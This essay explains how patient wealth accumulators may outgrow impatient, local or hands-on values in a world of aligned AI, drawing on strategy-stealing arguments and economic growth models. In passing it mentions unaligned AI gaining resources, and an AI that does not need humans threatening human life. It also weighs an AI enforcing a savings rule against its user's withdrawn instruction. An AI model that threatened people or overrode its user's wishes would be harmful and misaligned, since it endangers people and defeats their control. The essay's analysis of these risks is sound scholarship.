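# Do impatient, local and personally bound values lose influence to patient accumulators when everyone has aligned AI?

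## What does it mean for values to lose ground when everyone has aligned AI?

Values lose ground when the people who hold them control a shrinking share of whatever shapes the world. Researchers who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence mostly raise this worry about unaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that their users never wanted. A version of the worry remains even if everyone has an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its user wants. Users would still want different things, which would lead some to gather wealth and power and others to use them up or ignore them. The values of those who gather them might then come to dominate.

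Take three people with equal savings and equally capable aligned AIs. Nadia wants a good life now, and her AI helps her spend what she has on travel, friends and good food. Ingrid wants only for the valley where she lives to stay as it is. Samuel wants to personally raise his children and govern his town. A fourth person, Conrad, tells his AI to reinvest nearly everything so that he will have more later, though he has not decided what it is for. Conrad is a patient accumulator, and an AI that reinvested this way for itself would be one too. Will Conrad have more and more influence over the future, and should the other three mind if he does?

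### Share and holdings

Influence is anything that lets an agent shape outcomes, such as wealth, political power, military strength or control of AI systems. Some influence serves only one purpose. If Ingrid has a legal right to veto building in her valley, that right gives her power only there. Conrad's portfolio is flexible influence, because he can decide later what to use it for.

An agent's share of influence is its fraction of everyone's total influence, and that share can fall even while the agent's holdings grow. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a simple example. An investor with $100 mistakenly hands $50 to a rival firm. The investor then doubles his money every year, while the rival triples its money. After one year they hold $100 and $150, so the investor's share has fallen from half to 40 percent. After ten years he has $51,200, about a thousand times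 what he had after his mistake, but the rival has about $2.95 million, so his share is only 1.7 percent. No one sustains such returns for ten years, but a smaller gap in growth rates has the same effect over a longer time.

How much a falling share of wealth matters depends on what the money is used to buy. Conrad's wealth need not make Nadia's dinner more expensive, but it might raise the price of the hillside above Ingrid's valley, because there is only one and he can outbid her. Elections and wars depend almost entirely on relative strength, so people whose share shrinks lose power in them even if they are richer than ever.

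### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument that values need not lose ground comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Christiano hoped that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would still go, in expectation, to things that humans like, rather than the AI growing faster and ending up with everything.

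The hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption (Christiano 2019), which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. Flexibility matters because the AI may know exactly what it wants, such as paperclips, while humans are still deciding and need influence they can use once they have decided.

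Making money is an example of why copying might work. If the AI gets rich by founding companies and trading shares, humans with an equally capable AI can have it do the same and keep the profits. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, described a similar contest between a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes happy lives and the other makes paperclips.

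Christiano took the mathematics from Jessica Taylor, who proved two theorems about such contests in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players picks an action and then receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and they may depend on a fact about the world, *X*, that no player knows. The game is symmetric if swapping players, along with their actions, only swaps their shares in the same way, so no player has an advantage because of who they are.

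Now let an AI control 1 percent of the players and humans the other 99 percent. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's bloc.
2. Each group learns the AI's policy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and draws its own actions from the same distribution, independently of the other groups.
3. There are now 100 blocs of equal size with identical policies. By symmetry all of them have the same expected share, whatever *X* turns out to be.
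4. A hundred equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the AI expects at most one hundredth and the humans expect at least 99 hundredths.

Taylor states more generally that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected prize if it knows what the others are doing. The 99 groups do not have to coordinate. This strengthens the proof, because a large alliance is easier to spy on than a small one.

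The guarantee is still modest. Taylor agreed in the discussion below her post that it gives the majority only a share in proportion to its size. That share also rises in steps, so a coalition just short of two thirds is guaranteed only one half, and a commenter pointed out that in some games it can get no more. The proof assumes a prize of fixed size, so it doesn't cover wars and threats that destroy part of the prize. Taylor also saw a difficulty with copying. The right way to gather resources depends on one's situation, so a copier needs the rival's method for turning a situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from the rival's behaviour.

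Small groups get no comparable protection. Taylor's other theorem describes a game in which everyone picks one of *k* actions and the players who match the most popular choice split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random action always wins, while an outsider has only a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it. When *k* is large, the majority takes nearly the whole prize. Taylor built the game to make a point, not to predict how real economies behave. But it does mean that Ingrid and her neighbours, if they are few, cannot rely on the 99 percent argument, even if they copy Conrad in every detail.

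The more serious gap for Nadia, Ingrid and Samuel is that players in a unit-sum game care only about their shares. They can't consume a share, give it to a school or stay home with their children instead of competing for one. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two main reasons why copying might fail: the copier may not understand the rival's strategy, or may lack the means to carry it out. Equally capable AIs for everyone would largely remove both obstacles. Nadia's AI understands what Conrad's AI is doing and could do the same for her. If it did, she would keep her share but give up the life she wanted.

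Christiano judged his own assumption to be not really true but a good enough approximation, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Several concern AI more than human wishes. For instance, it may be easier to build AIs for goals that are easy to check, and an AI that does not need living humans can threaten human life more freely than humans can. The last is that people have preferences other than flexible long-run influence. This problem would be just as strong once everyone has an aligned AI, although some of the other ten would be much weaker. Carlsmith similarly distinguished the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values at all from the competitive disadvantage that comes from the content of those values. He argued that the disadvantage would remain even if the difficulty disappeared.

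### Three kinds of value that resist copying

Nadia has impatient values, which give most of their weight to the near future. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent gives less weight to later benefits. At a rate of 1 percent, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 61 percent as much as the same benefit today. At 5 percent, it counts for about 9 percent. A high rate need not be a mistake or a failure to think, since someone may reflect for years and still conclude that the people alive now matter most to her. In a comment on Christiano's post, riceissa listed six senses in which a preference can be "short" or "long", and distinguished the time horizon from the amount of reflection behind the preference.

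Ingrid has non-expansionist values, which either concern a limited place or community or object to expansion itself. Hers are of the first kind, so she doesn't mind other people settling Mars as long as they leave the valley alone. A neighbour who thinks it wrong for anyone to spread across untouched land has the second kind and would object to Mars as well. What Carlsmith called "locust-like" values are at the opposite extreme from both, because they prize growth and consumption for their own sake.

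Samuel's values are non-delegable, meaning they are satisfied only if he acts, decides or takes part in person. Carlsmith's talk distinguished the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith then described a common picture of the future in which everybody has an AI assistant that goes out, earns money, fights if it must, and returns with resources for its principal, the person it acts for. He found the picture strange and problematic, but thought it had some merit. It suits Nadia well enough but not Samuel, because part of what he values is his own labour. If an AI brought up his children better than he could, he would still have lost the thing he cared about.

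These traits are independent. A trustee who invests for two centuries so that there will always be money to mow the valley's meadows is patient and local. Nadia is impatient but glad to delegate, since she does not care who cooks the dinner. A general who wants to conquer a continent at the head of his own army has expansionist values that he cannot delegate, but he may be willing to wait decades for the right moment.

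The traits are worth distinguishing because each one interferes with copying Conrad at a different point. Nadia could copy him only by postponing what she wants. The trustee can copy him for a long time, until the endowment is large enough for the meadows, but then has little reason to continue except as a defence against people like Conrad. Samuel can let his AI run a portfolio as aggressively as Conrad's without giving up much, but he cannot postpone his children's early years until he is sixty, or hand the town council to an AI until he has time to govern.

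### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the share falls depends on behaviour and returns. If Nadia spends while Conrad reinvests, and both earn the same rate of return, hers falls. This differs from the waste people often have in mind when they complain about competition. Carlsmith distinguished contests that leave every participant worse off, such as arms races, from contests in which some values are simply at a disadvantage. Rivals in an arms race would all gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology may help them reach one. Conrad has no such reason to make an agreement, because he is getting what he wants, and for now Nadia is too.

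A value's share of influence may fall and still settle above zero. But if the gap in growth rates is permanent, the share keeps shrinking toward zero and the fastest grower ends up with practically everything, as in the case of the two investors. Christiano expected a milder outcome. He proposed considering only people's preferences about the long term, and thought that those who care less about it would suffer a one-time loss, after which the dynamics of copying would continue as before. Wei Dai doubted that the loss would happen only once. He added that even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's value if people would, on reflection, wish they had given the long term more weight.

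Biology offers some evidence against a single winner. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has displaced the rest. He attributed this to diminishing returns, to limited energy budgets that force organisms to specialise, and to the tendency of other species to evolve against a successful one. The comparison is only partial, because plankton cannot own capital and reinvest the returns for a thousand years, and Millidge acknowledged that long time horizons and large gaps in power could make AIs behave differently. Diminishing returns are the most likely of his explanations to carry over. If Conrad's returns fall as his fortune grows, the gap between him and Nadia may close before she has lost her whole share.

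Losing influence may not be bad for the people who lose it. Wei Dai argued to Christiano that even if humans can keep their share of flexible influence, the outcome may not be acceptable. He thought that people, including Christiano and sometimes himself, used "strategy-stealing assumption" for both claims. A person may also lose nearly all her share and still get an acceptable outcome. Nadia gives little weight to the year 2200, so she loses little by her own standards if Conrad's heirs own most of the world by then. Ingrid could hold a billionth of the world's wealth and have everything she asked for, provided that whoever holds the rest has no use for her valley or no right to touch it. Samuel can be a good father with a tiny share, but he cannot govern his town if Conrad's money decides its elections.

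## How fast do people who spend on the present fall behind?

Christiano expected people who care less about the long term to suffer a one-time loss of influence, and a simple example shows how large it might be. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 percent of all resources and spends everything on the long-run future, while humans hold the other 99 percent and spend a tenth of it on the future. The AI then spends 1 unit on the future and the humans spend 9.9, so the AI's share of long-run influence is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9.2 percent. That is about nine times its share of resources, but the humans still have more than 90 percent of the influence.

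The arithmetic is the same if every AI is aligned and people like Conrad own the 1 percent. Whether the loss happens only once depends on what everyone else does with the tenth they saved.

### What keeps the loss to a single occasion

Humans have to set the tenth aside once, leave it alone, and earn the same return on it as the AI earns. Both funds then grow by the same factor every year, so the odds stay at 9.9 to 1.

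If the next generation instead cares mostly about its own present and again spends nine tenths of the fund it inherits, the odds drop to 0.99 to 1, and the AI holds slightly more than half. If a third generation does the same, the AI holds 91 percent, even though each generation could describe its own decision as a one-time loss.

Even a true one-time loss can be severe for someone who starts without a large lead. Nadia and Conrad have equal savings. If Nadia sets aside a tenth of hers for the future and Conrad sets aside all of his, her share of their combined savings falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The humans who began with 99 percent lose only eight percentage points from the same tenfold cut.

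The condition about equal returns may fail too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after machines can do all work, Trammell and Patel (2025) pointed out that some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can cover. Fast-growing firms also stay private for longer, which keeps most savers from investing in them. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel thought AI might narrow the gap in returns between large and small investors by pooling small savings, but they doubted that the gap would disappear. If the humans' fund earned one percentage point a year less than the AI's, odds of 9.9 to 1 in the humans' favor would become even after about 230 years.

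A person who wants to spend only up to a fixed amount each year can fairly easily fall behind only once, when she sets aside enough money to fund that spending. Say Nadia has $1 million and wants at most $40,000 a year for travel and dinners. At a return of 5 percent, $800,000 pays for this forever, and she can leave the other $200,000 to grow as fast as Conrad's money. Faster growth helps her because she can fund the same spending with less money. At a return of 50 percent, she needs to set aside only $80,000 and can leave $920,000 to grow.

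### How a difference in patience compounds

Most people want more as they get richer, and for them the standard economic model gives a less comfortable answer. It uses three numbers: the yearly return on capital (*r*), the discount rate (ρ) and the curvature of utility (*s*), which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person spends more. At *s* = 1, known as logarithmic utility, doubling a person's spending adds the same satisfaction whether they start out poor or rich.

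Take an owner who lives on capital income alone and spends in the way that best satisfies her own preferences. If the return is steady, her wealth grows each year at the rate

(*r* − ρ) / *s*.

The result goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* applies it to how fast donors should spend. People save more when the return is higher, because waiting earns them more, and less when their discount rate is higher, because they value later spending less. Both effects are weaker for someone with a high curvature *s*, who dislikes having much more to spend in one decade than in another.

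If Conrad and Nadia earn the same return and have the same curvature, *r* cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between their discount rates divided by *s*. The speed at which their relative wealth changes therefore doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows.

Now suppose people like Nadia hold the 99 percent and people like Conrad hold the 1 percent, with *s* = 1. The two groups have equal shares once the patient group's holdings have grown by a factor of 99 relative to the other group's. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so if the discount rates differ by one percentage point, this takes 4.6 / 0.01, or about 460 years. If they differ by three points, it takes about 153 years. After as many years again, the patient group holds 99 percent. With *s* = 2, all these periods double.

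Nadia can become much richer even as she falls behind Conrad. If her discount rate is 4 percent and his is 1 percent, her wealth relative to his falls by about 26 percent in ten years, whatever the return. But her own fortune grows over that decade, by about a tenth if the return is 5 percent and almost a hundredfold if it is 50 percent.

The comparison between Nadia and Conrad depends heavily on the assumption that both live on capital alone. In the model in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), an impatient person who lives long enough runs down all her wealth but still has her wages. Full automation would eliminate those wages. Trammell and Patel argued that a family that splurged its fortune in such an economy could essentially never recover, because its members could no longer rebuild it by working. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel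 and Restrepo, 2022) found that automation increases inequality by raising the returns to wealth. That is compatible with *r* dropping out of the comparison between Nadia and Conrad, since both own capital and gain from a higher return, while people who own no capital do not.

### When faster growth does make it worse

Trammell and Patel expected interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent. Whether that speeds up Nadia's decline depends on how she decides what to spend.

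A person with logarithmic utility (*s* = 1) does best by spending a fixed share of her wealth each year, equal to her discount rate. A higher return lets her afford more now but also increases the reward for waiting, and these two effects cancel exactly. If her discount rate is 4 percent, she spends 4 percent of her wealth a year at any return, and the wealth of a rival who earns the same return but spends 1 percent grows three percentage points a year faster than hers.

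People often follow a different rule and spend a share of what their money earns. Suppose the majority consumes a tenth of its returns each year and reinvests the rest, while patient accumulators consume nothing. The gap between their growth rates is a tenth of the return *r*, so it widens when returns rise. If the majority starts with 99 times as much wealth, the accumulators catch up after about 919 years at a return of 5 percent, but after about 92 years at 50 percent.

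The old advice to live off the income and never touch the capital is riskier still, because the capital stays the same size while the rival's compounds at the full rate of return. The table gives the years until odds of 99 to 1 become even under each rule.

| What the 99 percent spend each year | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point more of their wealth than the rival | 460 | 460 | 460 |
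| Three points more of their wealth than the rival | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| A tenth of their returns; the rival spends nothing | 919 | 230 | 92 |
| All of their returns; the rival spends nothing | 92 | 23 | 9 |

Rapid AI-driven growth speeds up the relative decline of impatient people if their spending rises with their returns while their rivals' spending does not, but not if they spend a fixed share of their wealth. A trustee who spends each year's investment income on mowing the valley's meadows would be wise to change her rule before returns rise to 50 percent, if she cares about her share of total wealth.

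American law has an example of the safer kind of rule, which requires foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel thought this requirement would become nearly meaningless at very high returns, and it would barely slow a foundation's growth. But the foundation would still grow five percentage points a year slower than an owner who spent nothing. If it started with 99 times that owner's wealth, the owner would catch up in about 92 years.

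A careful planner can also spend a larger share of her wealth as returns rise. For any curvature *s*, that share is (ρ + (*s* − 1) × *r*) / *s*. With *s* = 2 and a discount rate of 1 percent, she spends 3 percent of her wealth a year at a return of 5 percent and 25.5 percent at a return of 50 percent. A rival with the same curvature would increase his spending by the same amount, so the gap between their spending rates would not change. A rival who starts with 1/99 of her wealth and always spends nothing would catch up in 153 years at the lower return and 18 years at the higher. The reassuring result that *r* makes no difference therefore depends on everyone having the same curvature, and there is no particular reason to expect that of an accumulator who finds the trillionth dollar as useful as the first.

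The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens if growth stops. When people consume a tenth of their returns, a rival who starts with 1 percent of the wealth catches up only after his fortune has grown by a factor of about 9 × 10¹⁹, or 66 doublings. Higher returns make the doublings arrive sooner, but an economy may hit physical limits long before the sixty-sixth. A gap in discount rates shifts wealth even without growth. If returns fell to zero and *s* were 1, Nadia would spend down her capital by 4 percent a year and Conrad by 1 percent, and she would fall behind exactly as fast as when returns are high.

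### Why people raid a fund they meant to keep

The loss happens only once if people leave the fund alone, but many would spend from it even if they wanted to save. Economists attribute much of this to present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available now.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, described quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a simple schedule of weights. Someone who discounts at a steady rate gives this year a weight of 1, next year δ, the year after δ², and so on, where δ is slightly below 1. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, where β is also below 1. Because β lowers the weight of every future year by the same proportion, it doesn't affect how she compares two future years, but it has a large effect on how she compares this year with any later one.

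Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, the values Laibson used in his example. Nadia can spend some money next year for 100 units of enjoyment, or wait one more year and get 140. Seen from today, the first option is worth about 59 and the second about 82, so she plans to wait. When next year arrives, spending immediately is worth 100 and waiting is worth about 83, so she spends the money, although she has learned nothing new and her circumstances are as she expected.

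Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, illustrated present bias with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. A person with present bias tends to take the shorter massage, but prefers the longer one if both are a week further away. According to Angeletos and colleagues (2001), such people miss their own savings targets, hold wealth in forms that are hard to sell so that they cannot spend it impulsively, and are still likely to borrow on their credit cards.

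Under logarithmic utility, if Nadia cannot bind her later self and knows it, she spends a constant share of her wealth every year, just as a person with a higher but steady discount rate would (Barro 1999, *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*). That effective rate is roughly her long-run discount rate, ρ, divided by β. If ρ is 2 percent and β is between one half and two thirds, she behaves as if her rate were 3 to 4 percent.

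If an owner has the same long-run discount rate but no present bias, his wealth therefore grows one to two percentage points a year faster than hers. Starting with 1 percent of the wealth, people like him would have as much as people like her in about 230 to 460 years, even though both groups give the same relative weight to any two years in the distant future.

### Could an aligned AI hold people to their plans?

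Full commitment would turn this yearly loss back into a one-time loss. Barro also modeled a smoother present bias, in which Nadia's discount rate starts at 52 percent a year and falls toward 2 percent over the next several years. Without commitment, her effective rate is 5.2 percent, so she falls behind someone who discounts at a steady 2 percent by about 3.2 percentage points a year. If they start equal and earn the same steady return, after a century she has about 4 percent as much as he does.

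If she can commit permanently to a spending plan today, she sets high spending for the first few years, because her impatience is at full strength when she makes the plan. After that, she spends at the 2 percent rate. The early spending leaves her about 5 percent poorer than the steady discounter, and that gap then stays constant.

Barro simulated a whole economy suddenly gaining this ability to commit. In the case with strong present bias and a broad definition of capital, consumption immediately jumped by 76 percent. For the first 5.4 years, the capital stock was lower than it would have been without commitment, and after that it was permanently higher. Anyone who measured the effect after two or three years would therefore conclude that commitment made people save less.

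Even a temporary commitment can slow the loss of influence. In the same simulations, the effective discount rate was 3.65 percent without commitment, 2.81 percent if people could fix their spending one year ahead, and 2.08 percent if they could fix it five years ahead. Against a rival with a steady 2 percent rate, odds of 99 to 1 would take about 280 years to fall to even without commitment, and more than 5,000 years with the five-year commitment.

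People already lock up their savings in imperfect ways. Laibson counted over two thirds of American household assets at the end of 1994 as illiquid, including pensions, homes and land. A contract that forces someone to save is harder to arrange. The saver can renegotiate it later, and US courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty for breaking it, because the other party loses nothing when the saver fails to save.

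An AI might be better at refusing to renegotiate. Trammell and Patel thought it could be much easier to get AIs to commit to a policy than humans, and they expected people to invest more in such commitments once a splurge became irreversible. But an aligned AI tries to do what its user wants, and next year Nadia will want the money. The AI could then hold her to her commitment only by following an instruction she has withdrawn.

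A delay would avoid some of that conflict. In Laibson's model, the owner of the illiquid asset has to begin a sale one period before receiving the cash. Nadia's AI could likewise carry out every withdrawal she ordered from the fund, but only after a year or, better, five. She would keep control of her money, but she would have to decide to spend it far enough in advance for her patient preferences to win out.

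The delay only works if Nadia cannot get around it. In Laibson's model, borrowing against the illiquid asset takes as long as selling it, but in a world full of capable AIs, another company's AI might offer her a loan against the fund within seconds. Laibson suggested that financial innovation had helped lower American savings rates by making wealth easier to reach, and Barro gave credit cards and cash machines as examples. AI could easily weaken more commitments than it creates.

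It is also unclear how many people would ask for one. Laibson (2018) distinguished sophisticated people, who foresee their own lapses, from naive ones, who expect to start saving next year and so see no reason to commit themselves. An AI that knew its user well could correct a naive forecast, but even a sophisticated person may not care enough to commit. In Barro's simulations, full commitment was worth about 26 percent of a household's initial capital when present bias was very strong, but only 1.4 percent when it was moderate. Moderate bias still raised the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 2.48 percent, which is enough to erase a 99-to-1 lead in wealth over patient savers in under a thousand years. The household has little reason to pay to prevent this, because nearly all of the loss comes too far in the future to matter much to it.

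Barro noted that a person with a constant discount rate chooses the same spending path whether or not she can bind herself to it. If Nadia, on reflection, gives each year 4 percent less weight than the one before, a perfectly reliable AI will spend 4 percent of her wealth every year, and Conrad will keep gaining on her. Christiano's one-time loss applies to someone with two separate aims, a good life now and some say in the distant future, who sets money aside for the second and intends to leave it there. Nadia has no reason to set up such a fund, even though her AI could guard it for her.

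## Do the most patient owners end up with all the capital?

The calculations so far took the return on capital as given. But if people like Conrad keep saving, the economy adds machines and buildings, and each new one usually earns less than the one before. The falling return slows the growth of Conrad's wealth, but in the standard theory Nadia still ends up owning nothing, because the return falls to a level at which only Conrad wants to hold capital.

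The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which ends with the conjecture that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". His argument covered only an economy in which everyone's wealth and spending have stopped changing.

### Why the return settles at one household's discount rate

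Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture. In the simplest version of his model, households work, save and spend, and they differ only in their discount rates. They cannot borrow against future wages, so nobody's wealth can fall below zero. This economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household spends all its wages.

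Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, explains that a household wants to keep its wealth constant only if the interest rate equals its own discount rate. Households face the same interest rate but have different discount rates, so they cannot all want to keep their wealth constant at the same time.

Suppose Conrad's discount rate is 1 percent and Nadia's is 4 percent, and measure the return after subtracting wear and tear. The economy then goes through roughly these stages.

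1. While the return is above 4 percent, both of them save. Capital piles up and the return falls.
2. Once the return is below 4 percent, Nadia starts to run down her savings. Conrad still adds to his, so the return keeps falling.
3. At 1 percent, Conrad stops adding. If the return slipped any lower, he would start to spend his capital too, which would make capital scarcer and push the return back up.
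4. At that return, Nadia can turn $100 into $101 by waiting a year, but she would want about $104. She keeps moving spending from later years to earlier ones until she has no savings left to move.

This need not take long once the return has settled. If Nadia has logarithmic utility and savings worth ten years of wages, she starts by spending about twice her wage, cuts her spending by 3 percent a year, and runs out of savings after about 24 years. She can spend everything because she will still have her wage, whereas someone without one would have to ration whatever was left and would never quite reach zero.

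### A proof that the economy gets there

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, studied a version of Becker's model in which people can adjust their saving at every instant. They proved that wages, returns and everyone's wealth approach Becker's resting point from any starting distribution. They also proved that after some finite date the most patient household owns the entire capital stock, even if it started with none, although the theorem does not establish how long this takes.

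The proof needs strong assumptions. A fixed number of households live forever, foresee all future wages and returns, and are too small to influence either. Their discount rates never change. There is no risk or tax, and the return on capital falls toward zero as capital grows relative to labour. Mitra and Sorger also assumed that one household is strictly more patient than all the others, which is why a single household ends up with all the capital. If a million households tied for the lowest discount rate, they could share the capital, but everybody less patient would still have none.

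The ban on borrowing protects the impatient. Mitra and Sorger recounted Truman Bewley's earlier result that without the ban, all but the most patient households consume nothing after some finite date, because they have already spent their future wages. Nadia, who loses her savings but keeps her pay in Becker's economy, would sign away her pay as well in Bewley's economy. If AI lenders let anyone borrow against any future income, the economy would look more like Bewley's.

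These outcomes involve no waste in the usual economic sense. Mitra and Sorger showed that nobody could raise total consumption at one date without lowering it at another. Hayashi's *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (2019) added that if households start with equal wealth and earnings, none envies another's whole path of spending, because the impatient had their share earlier. Hayashi found this less convincing if a "household" stands for a family over many generations, because people don't choose whether their ancestors spent the family's money.

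### What might leave the impatient with some capital

In most earlier work on Becker's model, time moves in steps, and the result is less clear-cut. According to Mitra and Sorger, Becker and Foias showed in 1987 that the capital of every less patient household must repeatedly fall to zero, but not that it stays there. In an example by Michael Stern, which Becker reported in a 2006 survey, every household keeps returning to positive capital forever. This requires wages or returns to keep fluctuating, so that even an impatient household saves in a good period before a bad one. In another example, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

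None of this gives Nadia much hope. The swings disappear when people can adjust at every instant. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reports that the economy also settles down when time moves in steps, if firms pay wages before production instead of after. A household that saves in one period to get through the next also isn't building a lasting fortune.

It would help Nadia more if people's patience changed with how much they spend. Say the return is 3 percent. Nadia's discount rate is 4 percent when she spends $80,000 a year but falls to 3 percent when she spends $40,000. Conrad's is 1 percent at $80,000 and rises to 3 percent at $10 million, because by then he has found more things he enjoys spending on. Once she spends $40,000 and he spends $10 million, neither wants to save more or draw down capital. If they live on capital income alone, she keeps about $1.3 million in capital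 and he keeps about $333 million. Hayashi credited Epstein and Hynes, and Lucas and Stokey, with working out when such a balance is stable. Their results require people to become less patient as they consume more.

If people become more patient as they get richer, the gap tends to widen. Hayashi considered this the more natural assumption, and built a model in which households can become more patient by spending money, chiefly on education, but lose that patience unless they keep spending. Households that start with enough money and patience invest in both, and their spending grows without limit. The others stop investing in patience, save less and grow poorer. A household can hold steady only if it starts exactly on the line between the two groups. So Ramsey's two classes appear even when everyone's patience can change, but we can't tell from theory alone whether real people become more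 or less patient as they get richer.

Suen kept discount rates fixed but assumed that people enjoy owning wealth as well as spending it, whether for status or because they treat getting rich as an end in itself. Each dollar Nadia keeps then gives her both interest and the satisfaction of having it. With a return of 1 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, she stops running down her savings when that satisfaction makes up for the three-point difference. When Suen fitted the model to American data, it produced a large group with little wealth and a very small group with a great deal. Impatient people keep some wealth, but most of them don't keep much. Suen also gave every household the same taste for wealth, and an accumulator with a stronger taste would pull further ahead.

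A progressive tax can also keep the most patient owners from ending up with all the capital, without any change in tastes, as Suen noted in a list of earlier findings. If capital earns 5 percent before tax, and the state takes a fifth of Nadia's capital income and four fifths of Conrad's, she gets a return of 4 percent and he gets 1 percent, so both can keep their wealth steady. Very rich owners may also choose to save less. Becker's households take the interest rate as given, but someone as rich as Conrad would notice that his saving lowers his return. He may then stop accumulating early, which leaves the return high enough for others to keep some capital.

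Death also breaks up fortunes. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, no single owner ends up with all the capital because some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs with randomly drawn discount rates. A patient founder's money eventually reaches an heir who would rather spend it. This effect would weaken if people lived much longer, or if an AI trustee kept following the founder's instructions after his death.

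Newcomers can have a similar effect. In Bouché and Pakhnin's model (*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, 2025), new people keep arriving with no capital, and nobody already there saves on their behalf. Capital per person stays constant only if existing owners keep adding to their fortunes, and they will do so only if the return stays above even the most patient group's discount rate. If the return is high enough, less patient people save as well. Bouché and Pakhnin proved that, depending on the economy, either the most patient own everything or others hold some capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can bring about the second outcome.

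A tax on wages is an odd item on that list. It presumably works by leaving patient workers with less to save, which makes capital scarcer and raises the return for everyone else. Ownership becomes wider, but people who live on their pay are not necessarily better off. Newcomers also need wages to save from, so under full automation the tax could not widen ownership this way unless someone gave them capital to start with.

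### Patient but wrong

Conrad might also lose because he misjudges the future. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies who survives in an economy where people disagree about what will happen. If markets are complete, meaning people can trade a claim on every possible event, whose consumption shrinks towards zero depends only on discount rates and beliefs. Among equally patient people, those who learn from evidence and did not rule out the truth at the start have the advantage.

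The cost of a wrong belief can be measured on the same scale as impatience. Suppose each year brings a boom or a slump with equal chances, and people can bet on which. Conrad thinks the chance of a boom is 60 percent, so he bets too heavily on booms and slowly loses money to people who know better. In this simple case, his error adds to his discount rate the amount

½ ln(0.5 / 0.6) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.4),

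or about 2 percent a year. With a true discount rate of 1 percent, he does as well as an accurate forecaster whose rate is 3 percent, and still outlasts Nadia at 4 percent. If he put the chance of a boom at 70 percent, the penalty would be 8.7 percent and she would outlast him. The two are level when he puts it at about 62 percent.

These differences would shrink if everyone had equally capable AIs. If Conrad's AI and Nadia's AI make the same forecasts, she can no longer gain from his mistakes, so patience matters more.

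It is harder to say how attitudes to risk affect who ends up with the capital. Trammell and Patel thought they would matter a great deal once AIs handle all investing, because the largest fortunes would go to people who follow something close to the Kelly rule, which is to choose the investments that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. For a repeated bet that doubles the stake with a 60 percent chance and otherwise loses it, the rule is to bet a fifth of one's wealth each time, and wealth then grows by about 2 percent a round in the long run. If people bet half their wealth each time, their average wealth is higher because a few lucky people become enormously rich, but a typical fortune shrinks by about 3 percent a round.

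In Blume and Easley's result for complete markets, attitudes to risk have no such role. The two claims are compatible because Trammell and Patel assumed that everyone saves at the same rate, while people in Blume and Easley's economy choose how much to save, and a cautious investor may save more. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells insurance against every event. Blume and Easley showed that in incomplete markets, tastes other than patience can affect who survives, and people with accurate beliefs may not win. A patient accumulator therefore also has to avoid investing too timidly or taking ruinous risks.

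### What the impatient keep

Ramsey expected impatient people to end up at subsistence level, but in Becker's model they live on their wages, and those wages may be good. Conrad's saving even helps Nadia in this model, because having more machines per worker usually raises her pay.

Suppose half the households are impatient, everyone earns the same wage, and labour earns two thirds of output. The impatient half then receives a third of all output while owning no capital. The patient half receives the other two thirds, split equally between wages and income from capital.

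If labour's share of output falls to 5 percent, the impatient half receives 2.5 percent of output and the patient half receives 97.5 percent. Output would then have to grow about thirteenfold for the impatient to be as well off as before. It might grow that much in an economy full of capable AI, so the impatient need not become poorer even if their share of income collapses.

Their influence suffers in either case. Nadia spends her wages on dinners and travel, so she builds up no shares or savings. Besides her pay, she has the ability to refuse to work, which gives employers and governments a reason to listen to her. That reason weakens as machines become able to replace her.

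### When machines can replace workers

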